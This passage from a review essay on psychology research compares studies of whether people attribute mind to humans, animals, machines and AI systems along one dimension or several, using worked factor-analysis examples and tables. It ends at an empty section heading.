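| Memory, self-control, morality, hunger, fear, pleasure | about 76% | 79.7% (Study 3) | about 1.2 |
| Memory, self-control, morality, hunger, pain, desire | about 79% | 83.3% (Study 2a), 82.2% (Study 2b) | about 1.1 |

The general factor is larger in the laboratory studies by only three or four percentage points, but that is enough to change the number of dimensions under the eigenvalue rule. With the 2007 characters, both sets of capacities would have had a second eigenvalue slightly above 1, and Gray and colleagues would have reported two dimensions. Tzelios and colleagues had second eigenvalues slightly or somewhat below 1 and reported one dimension. The two teams therefore disagree much less than their papers' titles suggest.

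The comparison also counters the criticism that the laboratory studies included too few agency capacities to find a second dimension. Only three of the 11 capacities used across the four studies (memory, self-control and morality) belong to agency on the 2007 list, but these three, along with hunger and fear, had the largest loadings on the contrast in 2007. The general factor still explained about 80% of the variance with a selection this favourable to a contrast, which is good evidence that the factor is robust.

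The shortage of agency capacities matters more for how the entities rank. None of the studies asked about planning, thought or communication, the capacities on which the United Nations, a court or Siri seem most likely to outscore a cockroach.

### Limits of the design

Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that 11 capacities may not cover all of mental life, and that a longer list might change the result. They say they kept the list short so that everyone could rate every entity on every capacity. Even with six capacities and 40 entities, each student had to give 240 ratings in one session. Using 40 capacities, as Weisman and colleagues did, would have required 1,600. They suggest spreading a longer questionnaire over several sessions, and systematically adding and removing capacities and entities to see how the results change.

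They also point out that the result hardly changed whether the list had nine capacities or six, and whether or not it included fear and pleasure. This is somewhat reassuring, but memory, self-control, morality and hunger were in every list and made up at least four ninths of each.

The bootstrap doesn't address this limitation, because it varied which students contributed to the averages but kept each study's entities and capacities the same. It supports the conclusion that similar students would produce the same result, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other entities or capacities. It also can't show whether older people, or people in other countries, would agree, which is why Tzelios and colleagues call for more diverse samples.

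The researchers averaged the ratings over students before counting components, explaining that earlier researchers had done the same. This is a missed opportunity, because averaging hides any disagreements among the students, and a design in which everyone rates every entity is unusually well suited to studying individuals. For instance, a researcher could test whether students who attribute more pain to a fish than their classmates do also attribute more memory to it.

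A final limitation is that principal component analysis detects only straight-line relationships. Tzelios and colleagues note that a method allowing curves might give a different answer. If people attributed hunger to nearly all animals but morality only to humans, both capacities could rise along a single scale of mind but at different points, and the resulting curve might wrongly appear as a small second dimension. This possibility favours the single dimension, but none of the nine methods can test it.

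### Earlier studies that used one score

Tzelios and colleagues cite nine earlier papers for a single dimension. Those papers mostly treated mind as one quantity because the researchers were studying something else and needed a measure of mind. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) reported four studies of how speed affects mind attribution. People were more likely to attribute mental states to people, animals, robots and animations that moved at about the speed of natural human movement than to ones that moved faster or slower. These mental states included intention, consciousness, thought and intelligence.

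A general impression of an entity, good or bad, can make ratings of several attributes rise together and so look like a general factor of mind perception. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) found evidence of this in two studies of walkers. Participants credited average-speed walkers with more positive mental traits than slow or fast walkers, but with fewer negative ones. The pattern held for both cognitive and emotional traits, and overall liking statistically accounted for it. If participants had rated only positive traits, they would have seemed to attribute more mind to the average-speed walkers.

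Another early study that used a single score led to a dispute about how much mind people attribute to patients in a persistent vegetative state. Gray, Knickman and Wegner (2011) told participants about a car crash victim who lived, died or entered a vegetative state. According to The Journalist's Resource, participants rated the victim's awareness, emotions and personality on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers concluded that people see vegetative patients as having less mind than the dead. Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd later found that this result disappeared when they clarified the wording of the questions. In Study 3 of the laboratory research, the dead person ranked third from the bottom and the brain-dead person twelfth. Brain death differs from a vegetative state, but this ranking also gives no sign that people generally attribute more mind to the dead than to unresponsive patients.

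### Why consistent answers are weak evidence

Researchers usually justify averaging several questions into one score by showing that the answers are internally consistent. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised capacities with an average correlation of r̄ between pairs, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

Alpha is 0 if the capacities are unrelated on average and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Researchers often regard 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough. But the formula contains only the number of capacities and their average correlation, and that average can be fairly high even when the capacities form separate groups.

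Suppose a questionnaire has 18 capacities in two groups of nine. Any two capacities in the same group correlate at 0.8, and any two from different groups correlate at zero, so the capacities form two independent dimensions of equal size. The average correlation is still 0.38, because nearly half the pairs are within a group, and alpha is 0.92. A researcher who looked only at alpha would average all 18 capacities into one score.

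In the 2007 survey, for example, the average correlation between the 18 capacities was about 0.87, according to the published loadings. That gives an alpha of about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, yet Gray and colleagues concluded from the same data that mind has two dimensions. A high alpha supports using the average as a reliable summary of how much mind people attribute to an entity, but it can't show that they attribute mind along only one dimension.

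For this reason, it matters little that Tzelios and colleagues did not report an alpha. The HRI Scale Database, which assesses questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, counts the omission against them in its entry *Unidimensional Mind Perception* and lists the research as meeting 8 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. In Study 3, the first component accounted for 79.69% of the variance in six capacities. That implies a high alpha for the averaged ratings, about 0.95, whether the remaining fifth of the variance is noise or a real difference between agency and experience.

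## Surveys in which each person rates many capacities of one entity

Averaging people's ratings hides their disagreements. Researchers can use those disagreements by asking each person to rate a long list of capacities for a single entity and analyzing each person's answers separately. These surveys provide the strongest evidence against a single dimension.

### A beetle, a robot and 21 entities

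Weisman and colleagues focused their 2017 studies on entities that people disagree about, such as beetles. If people judge only how much mind a beetle has, those who rate it higher on feeling pain should also rate it higher on memory. Ratings of adult humans can't show whether people connect the two capacities, because nearly everyone thinks humans have both. The 2007 survey could not test for this connection because each respondent considered only one capacity.

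American adults recruited online rated 40 capacities, presented in random order, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all capable") to 6 ("Highly capable"). The 405 people in Study 1 each rated either a beetle or a robot, and Study 2 repeated this with 406 new people. The 400 people in Study 3 rated the beetle and the robot side by side. The 431 people in Study 4 each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

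All four studies produced the same three factors, body, heart and mind. Each factor combined capacities for agency with capacities for experience. Self-restraint loaded on the same factor as guilt, working toward a goal on the same factor as seeing, and free will on the same factor as hunger. After rotation, the three factors explained 36%, 31% and 18% of the variance in Study 1, and 39%, 29% and 20% in Study 4.

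Before rotating the factors, Weisman and colleagues checked whether one was enough. They kept a factor if its eigenvalue was above 1, it explained more than 5% of the variance, and at least one capacity loaded more highly on it than on any other factor after rotation. Three factors met these criteria in every study, which counts against the claim that people judge *only* how much mind an entity has. But they interpreted only the rotated factors. These explained similar percentages of the variance, which can't show whether there was a large general factor before rotation.

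The calculation used for the 2007 survey, extended from two dimensions to three, recovers the unrotated factors from the published loadings. The loadings also give approximate correlations between simple averages of the capacities that belong most clearly to body (12 capacities), heart (nine) and mind (nine).

| | Study 1: beetle or robot | Study 4: 21 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by first unrotated factor | 41% | 61% |
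| Second | 13% | 8% |
| Third | 8% | 5% |
| Loading of pain on first factor | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Loading of guilt | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Loading of memory | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Loading of doing computations | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| Correlation of body and heart averages | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of body and mind averages | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correlation of heart and mind averages | 0.31 | 0.64 |

These are shares of the total variance in the 40 capacities. The published percentages come from a larger, 13-factor solution, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

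The ratings in Study 4 have a clear general factor, which rotation hid. All 40 capacities load on it in the same direction, and all except "doing computations" load at about 0.65 or higher. The general factor explains more than seven times as much variance as the second factor.

The largest factor in Study 1 is not really a general factor, so "how much mind" would be a poor name for it. It is only weakly related to memory and to detecting sounds (0.17), and raters who scored an entity higher on it tended to rate that entity as less able to compute.

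The choice of entities probably explains much of this difference. Weisman and colleagues picked the beetle and the robot partly because people were likely to see the beetle as better at experiencing and the robot as better at acting. Pooling their ratings will produce a contrast almost regardless of how people group capacities, because only the beetle gets hungry and only the robot computes. Study 4 has the opposite bias because it includes entities as different as a stapler and a human adult, which inflates the general factor.

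### Opinions about one entity at a time

Analysing the beetle and robot ratings separately avoids both biases. Weisman and colleagues originally planned to do this, but came to consider the plan flawed because it can only detect capacities that people disagree about within one entity and misses differences between entities. That is a good objection if the aim is to map all of mental life, but excluding differences between entities is an advantage when testing for a single dimension. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable result was that people distinguished emotional capacities from perceptual ones.

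In the 2019 dissertation, Weisman reports how the body, heart and mind scores correlated in later samples. Two of those samples consisted of adults who rated a beetle, a robot or both. The table gives the correlation in each sample.

| Pair of scores | Beetle | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Body and mind | 0.68 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.24 |
| Heart and mind | 0.43 and 0.58 | 0.08 and 0.23 |
| Body and heart | 0.38 and 0.42 | 0.69 and 0.63 |

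These correlations are within each entity, so differences between beetles and robots can't produce them. For the beetle, they fit a single general factor fairly well. People who thought a beetle had more bodily sensation usually also thought it could perceive and remember more.

The prediction fails for the robot. Knowing how much perception and memory someone attributed to it would barely help us guess how much pride or guilt they attributed to it. A narrow range of scores can weaken correlations, but it is probably not the main reason for this weak correlation. Most raters gave robots very low scores for body and heart, and those scores still correlated strongly with each other despite having equally narrow ranges.

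The robot results also help rule out the possibility that the beetle results arose because some people rate everything highly, which would make all the scores rise together. If that habit were strong, heart and mind scores should have correlated well for the robot too.

Across seven adult samples, Weisman applied three rules for deciding how many factors to keep, and none ever selected fewer than three factors. The only hint of a single factor came from a sample of four- and five-year-olds, in which a rule that penalises complicated models selected one factor, while other rules selected three or four. Weisman thinks children of this age already distinguish body from mind but have not yet separated out the heart. Young children's answers are also noisy, and a rule that penalises complexity tends to choose too few factors from noisy data.

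### A ladder with two bottom rungs

One pattern in the dissertation fits a single dimension better. Almost every adult rated an entity's heart no higher than either its body or its mind. People seem to think that pride and guilt require both sensation and thought. Capacities that build on one another in this way could form a scale on which having the higher ones implies having the lower ones. Such a scale is a single dimension even if the capacities on it correlate imperfectly.

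*How Does the Mind Grow?*, a survey of adults in six countries, found a related order in beliefs about human development. Participants thought that seeing, fear, hunger and pain emerge early, and that reasoning, beliefs, self-restraint and pride emerge later. However, the survey found two dimensions, and participants judged when capacities appear rather than how much of each an entity has.

A single dimension fails to describe people's ratings at the low end of the scale. If people used only one dimension, body and mind would have a fixed order, with one always coming before the other. In Weisman's samples, adults usually rated a robot's mind far above its body, but they rated body above mind for some other entities. Describing an entity that is high on one and low on the other requires at least two dimensions.

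### Malle's three components

Malle used a similar design but included more entities than a beetle and a robot. In Study 1, each of 148 undergraduates rated one of 16 agents, including a human adult, a rabbit, a robot, a city council and a large company. They judged 28 statements such as "can feel joy" on a scale from 0 ("Definitely NOT true") to 7 ("Definitely true"). In Study 2, 415 people recruited online each rated 54 capacities of an average adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot.

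Malle chose the number of components by parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data. Both studies yielded three components, which roughly match body, heart and mind. In Study 1 the components explained about 25%, 23% and 16% of the variance after rotation.

A second component can pass this test much more easily here than in the laboratory studies by Tzelios and colleagues. With 28 capacities and 148 raters, it has to explain only about 6% of the variance to exceed what chance would produce, compared with more than 20% with six capacities and 40 entities. Finding more than one component is therefore less surprising than it looks, and it doesn't show whether the extra components are large.

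The correlations between components are more informative. Varimax rotation forces them to be zero, so Malle also tried an oblique rotation, which allows the components to correlate. In Study 1 the correlations were 0.18, 0.21 and 0.42, and in Study 2 the highest was 0.30. If people judged mainly how much mind an agent has, these correlations should all have been high.

The three components in Study 1 correlate weakly, at 0.27 on average. If we treat each as a single capacity, a general factor would explain about half of their variance (0.27 + 0.73/3), compared with a third if they were unrelated. By contrast, plain averages of the experience and agency capacities in the 2007 survey correlated at about 0.89.

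This is good evidence against a dominant general factor, but it probably overstates the case. An oblique rotation favors components that each have their own set of capacities, but some capacities still load on more than one. In Malle's Study 1, 11% of the loadings were substantial loadings on a component other than the capacity's main one. The correlations between components leave out the variance shared through those loadings, so plain averages of the ratings in each of the three groups could correlate more strongly. This gap is very large in Weisman and colleagues' Study 4, where the varimax factors are uncorrelated but the plain averages correlate at 0.64 to 0.81.

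Malle did not report the first eigenvalue before rotation, but the other figures limit what it could have been. The first unrotated component must explain at least as much of the variance as the largest rotated one, or about 25%. The three components together explained 67.3%, and the second and third must each have explained at least as much as the fourth, which had an eigenvalue of 1.04, or 3.7%. The first therefore explained at most 60%. So the general factor could have been anything from minor to about as large as in Weisman and colleagues' Study 4.

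Malle may also have made the general factor look smaller by excluding people who gave nearly the same rating to every capacity. Ten people in Study 1 and 27 in Study 2 gave ratings that varied by no more than one point on the eight-point scale. Many had probably stopped paying attention, but someone who sincerely believed that an adult has every capacity in full, or that a company has none, would have answered the same way. Such answers fit a single dimension best. They came from only about 6% of the participants in each study, so including them would probably not have overturned the result.

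### Japan and Fiji

Some surveys that keep individual answers separate find two dimensions rather than three. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (McMurtrie, 2023) found two with 181 people. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) also reported two, from a survey of 500 Japanese people aged 17 to 75. Each person rated seven targets on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey: an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god.

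Takahashi and colleagues published unrotated loadings, so the general factor can be read directly from the first component. That component had an eigenvalue of 11.4 and explained 63.4% of the variance. All 18 capacities loaded on it in the same direction, from 0.62 for memory to 0.89 for consciousness. The second component had an eigenvalue of 2.2 and explained 12.3% of the variance, with planning at one end (0.59) and hunger at the other (−0.57). The first component explained about five times as much variance as the second, compared with about 11 times as much in the 2007 survey.

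They nevertheless named the first component experience and the second agency, as Gray and colleagues had. The names affect their conclusions. They report that robots and supercomputers scored higher on agency than adult humans, and suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do. But a high score on the second component means that planning was rated high relative to hunger. A supercomputer could score higher than an adult even if every respondent thought the adult was better at planning.

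The general factor in the same survey may partly reflect how favourably respondents viewed the targets, as in the study of walking speed by Hernandez and colleagues. Respondents also placed each target between 21 pairs of opposite adjectives. Most pairs, such as cold–warm, described a general impression, though a few, such as unconscious–conscious, named a mental capacity. The pairs that loaded most strongly on the first component of these ratings were bad–nice, negative–positive and unkind–kind, and scores on this component correlated at 0.80 with the general factor of mind. Alternatively, the correlation could arise because the targets with the most mind, such as a friend, happen to be the ones people like.

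On its face, the evidence from Fiji departs further from a single dimension. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, asked people to rate "most people" and God on 18 capacities adapted from the 2007 survey. Their samples were 186 American adults, 202 Canadian students, 214 Fijians of Indian descent and 77 indigenous iTaukei Fijians. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis and allowed the factors to correlate.

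The North American ratings of most people produced two factors, close to agency and experience. The Fijian ratings produced three, because agency split in two. One part covered awareness, knowing right from wrong and understanding others' feelings, and the other covered planning and thinking. Willard and McNamara also report how strongly the two parts of agency correlated in each sample:

| Sample | Correlation between the two parts of agency |
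|---|---|
| American adults | 0.73 |
| Canadian students | 0.53 |
| Fijians of Indian descent | 0.34 |
| iTaukei Fijians | 0.06 |

When Fijians rated God, experience rather than agency split into two dimensions, one covering hunger, fear and material desires and the other covering emotions such as pride and embarrassment. If that difference is real, people may use different dimensions for different kinds of entity.

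The Fijian factors are less well supported than the North American ones. Their loadings were weaker, perhaps because many participants had little experience with questionnaires. The planning-and-thinking factor consists of only two capacities, and the iTaukei sample was too small to analyse separately.

A deeper problem is that everyone rated the same kind of entity, and hardly anyone doubts that most people can think, plan or feel anger. Participants rated how *good* people are at things like remembering, so their answers may measure opinions about human nature more than attributions of mind. Someone can think that most people are quick to anger and bad at controlling themselves without denying that they have minds. In the North American data, self-control loaded slightly negatively on experience (−0.21), as one would expect on this interpretation. Such results could be consistent with a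 single dimension of mind, because that dimension was never meant to describe how well people use their minds.

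## Why the same judgments can yield one dimension or two

How much memory someone attributes to a dog depends partly on the dog and partly on the person. People generally credit dogs with more memory than fish, but they also disagree about dogs. Kenny (2020), in *Interpersonal Perception*, warns that researchers who don't break such judgments into parts sometimes reach mistaken conclusions. For mind attribution, separating the parts explains much of why the laboratory studies found one dimension while the surveys of single entities usually found three.

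### Differences between entities and differences between raters

Covariance measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, in their original units. (Correlation is the covariance of standardised scores.) Suppose many people each rate one entity on memory and pain. Each rating equals the entity's average plus the rater's departure from that average, so the covariance of memory and pain across all the ratings is the sum of two parts:

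- The between-entity part is the covariance of the entities' averages.
- The within-entity part is the covariance of the raters' departures from those averages.

If a share s of each capacity's variance lies between entities, the overall correlation is

r = s × r(between) + (1 − s) × r(within).

A study's design largely determines s. Averaging over n independent raters divides the within-entity part by n, so with a hundred raters almost all that remains is the between-entity part. If everyone rates the same entity, there is only a within-entity part, so s is zero. Pooling people who rated different entities mixes the two parts in proportions that depend on how much the entities differ.

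For example, suppose r(between) is 0.9 and r(within) is 0.2 for every pair of 18 capacities:

| Design | Variance between entities (s) | Correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over many raters | nearly 100% | 0.90 | 91% |
| Pooled raters, very different entities | 80% | 0.76 | 77% |
| Pooled raters, similar entities | 20% | 0.34 | 38% |
| All raters, one entity | 0% | 0.20 | 24% |

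The two correlations behind the table are the same in every row. Even so, a researcher who got the result in the first row would probably report a single dimension, while one who got the result in the last row would probably doubt that there was a meaningful general factor.

The beetle and robot surveys show how pooling affects real ratings. Body and mind scores correlated at about 0.7 among people who rated a beetle and 0.25 among people who rated a robot. In the first study by Weisman and colleagues, the pooled correlation was only about 0.25, rather than somewhere between those values, probably because people rated the beetle higher on body and the robot a little higher on mind. With only two entities, the between-entity correlation has to be 1 or −1, because two points always lie on a straight line. Here it was probably −1, which lowered the pooled correlation.

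### A worked example with nine entities

The between-entity part can itself conceal a disagreement between groups of entities. Imagine that people rate nine entities from 0 to 10, with these invented averages:

| Entity | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Fish | 3 | 4 |
| Dog | 5 | 8 |
| Child | 7 | 9 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 |
| Companion robot | 2 | 2 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 3 | 1 |
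| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 |
| Chess program | 4 | 0 |

Agency and experience correlate at 0.95 among the rock and the living things. Among the four machines they correlate at −0.85, so machines rated higher in agency tend to be rated lower in experience. Across all nine entities, the correlation is 0.83 and the first component explains 92% of the variance. That percentage hides the negative correlation among the machines, which make up nearly half the entities.

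Multiplying each entity's distance from the average on agency by its distance from the average on experience, then adding up the products, gives a total of 78.2 for all nine entities. Differences among the rock and the living things contribute 60, the gap between that group and the machines contributes 20.2, and differences among the machines contribute −2. The machines' reversed pattern hardly affects the total because the machines are so close together.

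A single score would not show the reversal either, because averaging agency and experience gives the companion robot, the vacuum cleaner and the chess program the same score of 2.

A small change to the list of entities can change how many dimensions the judgments yield. The next table adds a god (10 for agency, 2 for experience) and a company (8 and 1).

| Entities | Correlation | General factor | Contrast factor |
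|---|---|---|---|
| Four machines | −0.85 | 7% | 93% |
| Four machines, rock and adult | 0.89 | 94% | 6% |
| All nine | 0.83 | 92% | 8% |
| All nine and the god | 0.60 | 80% | 20% |
| All nine, the god and the company | 0.49 | 75% | 25% |

Adding only a rock and an adult to the machines turns a nearly pure contrast into a nearly pure general factor. Adding one god then more than doubles the contrast's share among the nine. A single god would matter less in a longer list, which may partly explain why God, a court and the United Nations did not produce a large contrast among the 40 or more entities in the laboratory studies.

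### The range of entities in real studies

The effect of range is especially clear for hunger and memory. The loadings that Weisman and colleagues published imply that the two capacities correlate at about −0.2 when people rate a beetle or a robot, and at about 0.5 when they rate one of 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult. The 40 capacities, the rating scale and the online recruitment were the same in both cases. In the smaller set, people attribute more hunger to the beetle and more memory to the robot. The larger set includes inert objects, to which they attribute neither capacity, and many mammals, to which they attribute both.

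Narrowing the range to animals also seems to bring out a second dimension. Tzelios and colleagues describe research by Callahan and colleagues, who collected ratings of 36 nonhuman animals on 40 capacities and found two factors. One covered emotive traits such as guilt and shame, and the other covered cognitive traits such as intelligence. Without rocks and people at the extremes, differences among animals had more influence on the result. However, the two factors don't rule out a large general factor, since rotation could have split a general factor into two.

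Malle's fourth study provides another, less clean comparison. In it, 304 people judged the capacities of an adult, a two-year-old, a home robot or a military robot. Three components explained 71% of the variance. Another 159 people said which capacities they would *want* a home or military robot to have. Three components explained only 52% of the variance in their answers, and Malle could interpret the results only after allowing five. The narrower range of entities probably contributed to this, and the change of question may have too, because people may want a robot to feel joy and not pain while believing that it can feel neither.

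The contrast between agency and experience can completely dominate the differences between entities when people attribute about the same amount of mind overall to each. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people interact with food, viewers rated an edible agent in two videos on the 2007 capacities. Median agency was 0.97 standard deviations higher in one video, and median experience was 0.67 standard deviations higher in the other. Because there are again only two points, and the two ratings differ in opposite directions, the between-entity correlation is −1. Studies of machines will probably show a similar but smaller effect because, according to Ladak and colleagues, earlier work generally found that people attribute less experience than agency to AI systems and see larger differences among them in agency.

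The right range depends on the question. A set running from rocks to adults can show how people order everything they know, while a set of machines can show how they tell machines apart. It is a mistake to apply a percentage from the first set to the second.

### The number of capacities

The short lists in the laboratory studies made a second dimension unlikely to appear. To isolate the effect of list length, suppose a questionnaire has m agency capacities and m experience capacities. Any two from the same group correlate at a, and any two from different groups correlate at b. The eigenvalues are then 1 + (m − 1)a + mb for the general factor, 1 + (m − 1)a − mb for the contrast between agency and experience, and 1 − a for every other component.

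With a = 0.85 and b = 0.7, the results for three lengths of questionnaire are:

| Capacities | General factor | Contrast factor | Each remaining component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.80 (80%) | 0.60 (10%) | 0.15 |
| 18 | 14.10 (78%) | 1.50 (8%) | 0.15 |
| 40 | 31.15 (78%) | 3.15 (8%) | 0.15 |

The shares barely change, but the contrast's eigenvalue rises from 0.60 to 3.15. Keeping only eigenvalues above 1 would therefore yield one dimension with six capacities and two with 18 or 40. The contrast also becomes easier to distinguish from later components, going from four times their size to 21 times.

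The general factor's share with six capacities is close to the real figure from the largest laboratory study, and the contrast's eigenvalue with 18 is close to the real figure from the 2007 survey. The number of capacities could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

### Ratings of a single entity

If everyone rates the same entity, differences between entities such as rocks and gods can't affect the result. It depends only on how raters disagree, and they don't disagree about everything. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 US adults to rate large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on 40 capacities, most of them from the body, heart and mind surveys. They again found three factors, which they called emotional, cognitive and physiological.

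After a varimax rotation, the factors explained 26.4%, 14.6% and 4.8% of the variance. As with Malle's first study, these figures imply that the general factor explained at least 26% of the variance before rotation and at most about 46%, the total for all three factors. Even the upper limit is well below the general factor's share in the survey of 21 entities, which was over 60%. The study's design may also have contributed to the general factor, because three quarters of the participants had first watched one of three videos about language models. Those who saw the models presented as companions gave higher ratings for both cognition and emotion, which would make the two correlate in the pooled data.

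The same study shows that an analysis of one entity leaves out differences between the capacities' average ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the cognitive capacities averaged 4.60 and the physiological ones 1.12. That gap of about three and a half points is probably the most important fact about how these people saw language models, but it doesn't affect the factors, because correlations across raters don't depend on each capacity's average.

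Results for single entities also vary with the entity. *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* reports separate analyses of ratings of a club, a company and the members of each. These yielded two factors for the club and the company but three for their members. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* used the 2007 capacities for a single robot. Its first experiment produced three components: experience, agency, and a mixture of morality and understanding emotions. The researchers then forced the analysis to produce two. So body, heart and mind may describe some entities better than others, and a paper can report two dimensions even when its data did not favour two.

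Rating habits can also make judgments appear to have one dimension. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that this habit raises the correlations among all the items and should produce a component on which every item loads positively. A general factor of mind would produce the same pattern. If people's opinions about 18 capacities were unrelated, but a habit of rating high or low accounted for a fifth of the variance in each, every pair would correlate at 0.2. The first component would then explain 24% of the variance, as in the last row of the first table, without anyone having an opinion about how much mind the entity has.

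### How large rating habits are

Research on personality gives some idea of how much these habits matter. In *Perceiver Effects in Person Perception Reflect Acquiescence, Positivity, and Trait-Specific Content* (2022), Heynicke, Rau and colleagues had 3,963 people in Germany each watch videos of 10 strangers and rate them on 30 adjectives, half favourable and half unfavourable. This balance separates acquiescence, which raises all the ratings, from positivity, which raises only the favourable ones.

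Differences between the strangers accounted for about 16% of the variance, and differences in how raters judged strangers in general accounted for about 14%. The other 70% was a mix of error and raters' reactions to particular strangers. Of the 14% due to raters, positivity made up about a quarter and acquiescence less than a tenth. The rest included tendencies to see other people as high or low on a particular trait.

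If these proportions held for a single entity, where the 16% disappears, acquiescence would add less than 0.02 to the correlation between two capacities, and positivity about 0.04. These amounts are far too small to explain the correlations of 0.38 to 0.75 among the body, heart and mind scores for a beetle.

The comparison is imperfect because people may rely more on habit when guessing whether a beetle feels pride than when judging a person on film. The rater's influence also varies by trait. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces and found that some impressions depend mostly on the rater and others mostly on the face. Still, to produce the beetle result, habit would have to affect judgments of minds many times more strongly than judgments of personality.

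### Three explanations of a general factor

A general factor too large to be explained by a rating habit could still arise in several ways. People might form one overall judgment of how much mind an entity has and infer its capacities from that judgment. Someone who decided that a lobster has very little mind would then give it low ratings for both memory and pain.

Alternatively, people might judge each capacity separately, using what they know about the world. Chimpanzees seem to remember more, plan more and have richer emotions than worms, so accurate judgments of memory, planning and emotion would be correlated. The correlation would come from differences between the animals, and people wouldn't need an idea of "how much mind" each animal has to produce it.

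The ratings may also reflect a halo effect, in which a general impression, usually of how good or likeable something is, influences judgments of its particular qualities. The earlier findings about likeable walking speeds and the close match between mind ratings and favourable adjectives in Japan make this hard to dismiss. Similarly, Heynicke and colleagues found that raters' positivity correlated at 0.55 with how likeable they found the strangers.

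All these explanations predict a large general factor in averages across entities, so collecting more averages would not decide between them. They make different predictions about individual raters and about unpleasant capacities:

| Explanation | Raters' departures from an entity's average | Unpleasant capacities, such as rage or cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment of mind | Rise and fall together for every capacity | Rise with the pleasant ones |
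| Separate judgments of related facts | Agree only where people think the capacities are connected | Rise with the pleasant ones across animals |
| Halo effect | Rise and fall with how much the rater likes the entity | Fall as the pleasant ones rise |

The available results best fit separate judgments of each capacity, though not decisively. Heart and mind scores rose together for a beetle but hardly did so for a robot. People who judge each capacity from what they know have good reason to connect memory with emotion in an animal, because the two go together in animals they have met, but they have no such experience of machines. If people instead started from one overall judgment of mind, the scores should rise together for a robot too. A halo effect would also produce a stronger link for the robot than the one found, unless people's liking for robots hardly varies.

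*Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* reports some evidence on the other side. The researchers changed a robot's behaviour so that it reached the same goal in different ways (equifinality). They expected a fairly specific effect, but participants rated the robot higher on every behavioural characteristic except speed, and also on agency, experience, animacy and intelligence. One overall judgment would easily explain this, and so would a halo effect. But flexible behaviour is reasonable evidence of several capacities, so people judging each one separately might also have raised most of their ratings.

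### Multilevel and bifactor models

A multilevel model would apply the distinction between entities and raters to a whole questionnaire. If everyone rates every entity, the model can divide each rating into a part due to the entity, a part due to the rater's general habits, a part due to that rater's opinion of that entity, and error. Researchers can then calculate the correlations between capacities separately for each of the first three parts. The correlations for raters' opinions of particular entities are the most useful here, because they show whether someone who rates a fish's memory unusually high also rates its capacity for pain unusually high. If the model includes liking, researchers can also estimate how much of the correlation remains among people who like the fish equally.

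A bifactor model addresses a different question, namely how much the capacities share beyond the general factor. It gives every capacity a loading on one general factor and another on a specific factor:

rating of pain = g × general factor + e × experience factor + error

A capacity such as planning would load on the agency factor instead of the experience factor. If the loadings on these two specific factors were all close to zero, a single score would lose almost no information.

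Weak agency and experience factors might reflect the questionnaire more than the people who answered it, though. Petras, in a dissertation on bifactor models, explains that weak specific factors are common and that psychological questionnaires, as usually designed, should be expected to produce them. A bifactor model also can't show why there is a general factor, because one overall judgment, separate judgments and a halo effect could all produce the same loadings.

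No one appears to have published either kind of model for ratings of mind. The largest laboratory study by Tzelios and colleagues already has the data for a first multilevel attempt, since 156 students each rated 43 entities on six capacities, giving 6,708 pairs of rater and entity. Six capacities are probably too few for a convincing bifactor model, because each specific factor would rest on only three. A better study would have everyone rate about a dozen varied entities, including several machines, on all 40 capacities from the body, heart and mind surveys, and also report how much they like each entity. Each person would give about 490 ratings, which would take two sessions about as long as the students' single session.

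## Ratings of robots and AI systems

The laboratory studies included only two pieces of software, Siri and Google, and the beetle surveys included only one robot. Testing whether people rank machines in the same order on agency and experience requires ratings of many different machines. Ladak and colleagues collected such ratings, and studies of chatbots add evidence about individual raters.

### Fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities

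Ladak and colleagues chose AI systems that do very different jobs, all from 2024 or earlier. They compared them with an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate. Each person rated 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random, so about 490 people rated each one.

Participants saw a picture of the entity and a two-sentence description, then answered the four questions about planning, self-control, pain and pleasure. The descriptions all had the same structure, but some may have suggested the answers. For example, participants read that Jennie, the robotic puppy, provides "companionship and emotional support" and that Cicero, the Diplomacy program, can negotiate and deceive. Many had never encountered some of these systems, so they probably relied mostly on the descriptions and pictures.

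All 14 AIs scored between the hard drive and the toddler on agency. Their ratings spanned only 17.6 points on agency and 12 points on experience, compared with about 90 and 93 points among all 26 entities.

Ratings on the two scales were mostly similar across the whole list. The objects and the river scored very low on both, most of the animals scored fairly high on both, and the adult scored highest on both. The corporation was one exception, scoring high on agency and low on experience.

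The toddler's agency score was statistically indistinguishable from Cicero's, but the toddler's experience score was among the highest, while Cicero's was below Jennie's 16.87. A chicken also scored about the same on agency as five of the AIs and far higher than any of them on experience. These exceptions are much larger than the reversal between Jennie and Cicero, and with about 490 raters per entity, sampling error can't explain them.

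### The order of the AIs

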